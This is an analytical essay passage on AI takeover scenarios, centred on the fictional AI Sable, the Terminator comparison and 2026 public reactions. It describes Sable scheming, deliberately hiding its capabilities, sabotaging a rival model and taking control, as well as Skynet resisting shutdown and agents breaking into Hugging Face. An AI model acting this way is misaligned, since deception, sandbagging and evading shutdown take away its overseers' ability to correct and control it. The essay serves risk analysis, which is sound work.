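Most of the dramatic features have causes within the scenario. In a film, a machine that secretly solves a great mathematical problem would be showing off, but Sable has a reason to hold back, since a proof would make Galvanic examine Sable more closely. Sable's goals also explain the sabotage of the smaller model.

The book's plot depends less on its special technology than it seems to. AI in Context made a 40-minute video of the story in which Sable reasons in ordinary text, runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind, and retrains itself directly, but still follows the same path. This suggests that a critic who shows that nobody will build Sable's memory or its private language has refuted only some details. The retelling doesn't make the path probable, though. Unlike a single mind, thousands of copies can disagree and have to coordinate.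 In July 2026, for example, one of the agents attacking Hugging Face complained that others were ignoring it.

Galvanic's safety measures exist purely for dramatic reasons. Asked *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer, "To provide a challenge to Sable." They think the most reckless real companies would take fewer precautions, but an AI that faces no obstacles makes a poor demonstration. This is a reasonable choice for a book, though a forecaster should base the level of care on how real companies behave.

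Sable's motive passes because it doesn't depend on hatred and each step behind it has a cause. According to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the story shows how an AI is liable to end up with "weird and unintended preferences" (misalignment), and Sable can satisfy more of these if people can't interfere (instrumental convergence). Passing means only that the motive isn't borrowed from a film. It doesn't establish how often training would produce such preferences, or whether a model would act on them unprompted. One critic of the story points out that a current model may readily suggest, when asked, that an AI would want new skills, which is quite different from forming that wish by itself in the middle of training.

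The Sable story only partly avoids the convention of an even fight. Humans lose, which isn't the usual ending. But Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately kept Sable fairly unintelligent for as long as possible because, as *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* explains, they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". If Galvanic had simply told Sable to improve itself, the story could have jumped from the start of its first chapter almost to the end. Yudkowsky and Soares consider that entirely plausible, but readers would have found it harder to believe. Screenwriters draw out the struggle for much the same reason. The distortion may make the danger look smaller than Yudkowsky and Soares think it is.

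The story also has only one AI as capable as Sable, just as *The Terminator* has only one Skynet. *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* defends this with precedents. AlphaGo, the first program to beat a human champion at the board game Go, and ChatGPT were each more or less alone in their class when they came out. Yudkowsky and Soares add that similar systems can have very different effects. If each neutron in a nuclear reaction produces 0.98 new ones on average, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to about 130 after a hundred generations. If each produces 1.02, they grow to about 7,200. This shows that a small difference can matter greatly around a threshold, but not that intelligence has a threshold where the story needs one. Rivals also followed both AlphaGo and ChatGPT. There is therefore an argument for the single AI, but not a very strong one.

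Sable does worst on Brooks's question. The story starts as soon as possible, which Yudkowsky and Soares admit they chose partly because it makes the story much easier to write. The result is today's world with one new twist. When asked *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they answer that preparation probably wouldn't help. Governments could make laboratories check every order for synthetic DNA, but a laboratory in another country might fill a suspicious order for enough money. Companies could use AI to repair their networks, but the American telephone network still has a hole that lets foreign spies listen to officials' calls. Even if people closed all these routes, a superintelligence would find another.

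The last part of this answer doesn't fit the story very well, because it concerns a superintelligence and the Sable of the middle chapters is weaker by design. Defences that would be useless against a superintelligence might stop Sable while it is still copying itself and learning biology. So the changed world that Brooks asks for could matter at the stage where the story leaves it out.

The website sketches a version that answers Brooks better. AI spreads slowly through the economy for years, often doing things nobody quite intended, and people keep patching it. This mostly works until, "on some Tuesday", AI systems acting together become able to cut humanity out if they try. People in this version have as much experience with AI as Brooks could want, but they still lose, because experience with systems that can't win may not teach them much about systems that can.

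Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that institutions in their story respond too little. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* calls the carelessness of Galvanic, the story's AI company, and of humanity at large "one of the weakest points in the story", because a more cautious company would have noticed its AI, Sable, scheming and shut it down. They defend the depiction by saying that real companies already ignore warning signs and that they expect real blunders to be worse. They add that a more careful Galvanic would need a smarter Sable, which is harder to write about, and that if three responsible companies hold back, a fourth can still go ahead.

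In 2026, OpenAI kept running agents after they had caused an outage, which makes Galvanic's mistakes look quite realistic. But after the break-in, OpenAI locked the model away and delayed its largest training runs, so a revised scenario should include a response of that size and explain why it isn't enough. One firm's caution might fail for the reason given in the argument about the fourth company, but governments can restrain all four, so the scenario also has to cover what governments do.

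For the last question, a reviewer can replace the extinction with an ending in which Sable controls the world's important computers and people survive. Nearly everything up to the sabotage of the smaller model still makes sense, because secrecy and reliable copies are useful for almost any purpose. The pandemic needs more support, because it makes sense only if weakening humanity helps Sable more than the risk of discovery hurts it. A reviewer with limited time should probably spend most of it on the pandemic.

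The final chapter has a different problem because its technologies are speculative. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* says that the exact technologies are hard to predict, but that approaching the limits of physics is an "easy call". Brooks thinks that claims about technology this far away can't be refuted. If somebody showed Isaac Newton a smartphone, he writes, Newton might wonder whether it could also turn lead into gold, because he would have no idea of its limits. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the limits of physics, so their superintelligence isn't quite magic. But those limits are so distant that they rule out very little, and a reader can't check the chapter as she can check the break-in. The path to catastrophe doesn't depend on this chapter, though, because the catastrophe has already happened if Sable has taken over.

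Readers who don't believe the story are invited to write an equally detailed one of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares report that optimistic versions tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. The exercise is good, but they judge the results by the arguments of their own book, and someone at Mechanize might well find the same stories realistic.

### "AI Risk is Like Terminator"

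A reviewer trained to find film conventions may start to reject any scenario that contains one. People who worry about AI have often encouraged this by insisting that their concerns have nothing to do with *The Terminator*. The pseudonymous writer skluug objected to this claim in an Effective Altruism Forum post called "AI Risk is Like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not".

The post starts from a March 2021 podcast in which the journalist Matt Yglesias played a clip from the second *Terminator* film and asked whether that kind of thing was for real. His guest Kelsey Piper, who reported on AI risk, said it didn't look much like *Terminator* and made fun of stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity". In a 2018 interview with Yudkowsky, the podcaster Sam Harris had also dismissed the "Terminator scenario", in which AI spontaneously turns malicious. Yudkowsky said everybody was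 annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

Skynet attacks people when they try to shut it down because it sees them as a threat, not because it hates them. As skluug points out, this is close to instrumental convergence, and the clip Yglesias had played included the explanation. People who complain about hateful machines may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine compares humanity to a plague. A Vox article by Dylan Matthews argued that an AI disaster wouldn't look like *The Terminator*, and described Skynet as something people built on purpose to slaughter other people. In a reply under the post, someone who appears to be Matthews admits to not having seen the film in a while.

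The usual disclaimer, that the danger is nothing like *Terminator*, misdescribes the film and can mislead people about the risk. Someone who hears it and then hears about machines that might exterminate humanity will wonder whether she has misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something.

Skluug concedes that the time-travelling assassin is absurd, although people who ask about *Terminator* aren't usually asking about him. Skluug also concedes that the film's humans and machines fight on fairly equal terms, probably because the plot depends on it, and that the machines never do anything very clever, whereas a real superintelligence would be "worse than Terminator". Finally, Skluug acknowledges that many researchers expect other kinds of failure, such as Christiano's slower scenario about measurable goals.

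Applying the six questions to the Terminator films gives much the same result. Skynet's motive passes, or nearly passes, since the films don't say what goal its survival would serve. The war fails the question about an even fight. Someone who judges the film as a whole will either reject the motive along with the war or accept both, and may then worry about armies of humanoid robots.

The post's closing argument, that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because AI might really do so, goes too far. People also write stories about ghosts, and this story includes time travel, so the existence of a story doesn't show that its events could happen.

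Commenters raised other objections. One argued that busy officials and engineers decide within seconds whether an idea is worth their time, and may assume that anybody who mentions the film got the worry from it. Another said that people learn from the film to look for danger in humanoid robots, when a system without a body could be just as dangerous. A third complained that hours of the film are about humans beating robots in physical fights and only minutes are about the actual problem. But a commenter who had often explained AI risk found that listeners easily separated the time travel from the concern about misaligned AI. The same commenter had repeated many of the usual complaints about Skynet before watching the second film, and was embarrassed to find its portrayal fairly close to the real concern.

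In a follow-up, the author conceded that calling the disclaimers "fundamentally dishonest" had been too idealistic, because whether one thing is like another is highly subjective. The author also admitted leaving out the killer robots, and said they should have specified in the post that it was only about existential risk from misaligned AI and not, for example, about mass surveillance. But the author still thought the film was a better comparison than Piper's own, the cigarette company Philip Morris.

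Much of this disagreement is about persuasion, and one commenter sensibly suggested testing the different messages on people. The closest evidence is probably the survey experiment on autonomous weapons, in which the name "killer robots" made no significant difference in the sample as a whole. This is weak evidence against both sides, since it suggests the comparison may not help or harm very much. A reviewer doesn't have to settle the disagreement, because she needs to know whether the mechanism works, and that doesn't depend on how an audience reacts to its name.

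### "Sci-fi" in September 2026

The same confusion returned on a larger scale in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and a colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Days later Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Critics answered that this was science fiction.

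A simple way to judge such an answer is to delete the label and see what is left. In CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press report, the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade says that the arguments don't hold water, calls them "sci-fi", and says they appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". He adds that they help AI companies to recruit. Without the label and the insult, the recruiting is the only reason he gives. It is a good reason to distrust a company's testimony about its own importance. It fits Coxon poorly, since he had just left, and it says nothing about whether any step in a scenario could happen. (Guerrero-Saade may have better reasons than the report had room for. He sits on a council that advises OpenAI on extreme risks.)

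Coxon had made the label easier to apply by writing that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". If someone says that everyone may die but can't say how, it is reasonable to ask for a mechanism. But the same report also contains an objection that doesn't depend on the label. Some experts doubt that bots could take over the entire internet, because it is too divided, and an engineer could check that claim network by network.

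Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* rejects a "Hollywood-style war" and gives real arguments against it. AI depends on electricity, cooling, special chips and technicians. If people cut these off, it stops in most scenarios, and an intelligent machine would know that destroying its own supply chain was self-defeating. This is a strong objection to scenarios in which a machine attacks early, but a much weaker one to scenarios in which it waits until it can do without people or persuades them to keep it running. The objection also assumes that people know when to shut the machine down, and OpenAI's alarm went off eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. The article says that AI would gain control, if at all, by influencing people, and it warns about systems that pursue narrow objectives with access to critical infrastructure. It therefore has much in common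 with the people it criticizes, though the word "Hollywood" obscures this.

Franzen's case hardly depends on the "science fiction" label. He argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, that people would have other powerful AIs on their side, and that humans who misuse AI are the greater danger. The first argument assumes that intelligence brings good values with it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a more intelligent Sable would only see more clearly what it could gain by getting rid of human control. Franzen also claims only that such an AI wouldn't exterminate people *deliberately*, so his argument doesn't cover Critch's automated firms. His second argument is better because it directly challenges the story of Sable, which has no comparable rival, but it works only if the friendly AIs really are friendly and aren't too far behind. His third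 argument could be true without making a takeover unlikely.

### A rule, and some attempts to break it

These cases suggest that reviewers should check the mechanism when a scenario resembles a film, but should not count the resemblance itself for or against the scenario.

The rule gives sensible results where the answer is known. A scenario in which machines farm people for electricity resembles *The Matrix*, and it fails because a human body produces so little power. A scenario in which AI agents escape a test and break into another company also resembles several films, but this has happened. In both cases, a reviewer could use the resemblance to decide what to check, then judge the scenario by what she knew about bodies or computer networks.

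A reviewer should check the mechanism of every scenario, but her time is limited, and she can use resemblances to films to find steps the writer may have copied without thinking. Resemblances are less useful for finding missing steps. Critch's production web resembles hardly any film, but it is still missing a step at the point where its firms stop serving their owners.

A better objection is that film-like scenarios may be worse on average, because some writers use film conventions only out of habit. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 scenarios. Forty resemble films, and 10 of these have a sound mechanism. Of the other 60, 25 do. Before she reads a scenario, knowing that it resembles a film lowers the chance that its mechanism is sound from 35 percent to 25. If she could check the mechanism perfectly, the resemblance would no longer matter after the check. But suppose she passes every sound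 scenario and mistakenly passes one in five of the unsound ones. Then 16 film-like scenarios pass, of which 10 (about 63 percent) are sound, and 32 of the others pass, of which 25 (about 78 percent) are sound. So with an imperfect check, the resemblance should still count slightly against a scenario.

That would be a real exception to the rule if the invented numbers were right, but the opposite could just as easily be true. A writer who fears ridicule might drop every film-like scenario except those she has unusually good reasons for, so the ones that reach a reviewer would be better than average. Nobody seems to have collected the real numbers. Until somebody does, it makes more sense to check a film-like scenario twice than to rate it lower.

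An organisation could also test whether its reviewers follow the rule. It would write up one mechanism as a thriller with a named machine and as a dry technical memo with the same steps, then give each version to half the reviewers. If reviewers give the thriller a higher probability, the story is persuading them. If they give it a lower one, they are probably marking it down for looking like a film.
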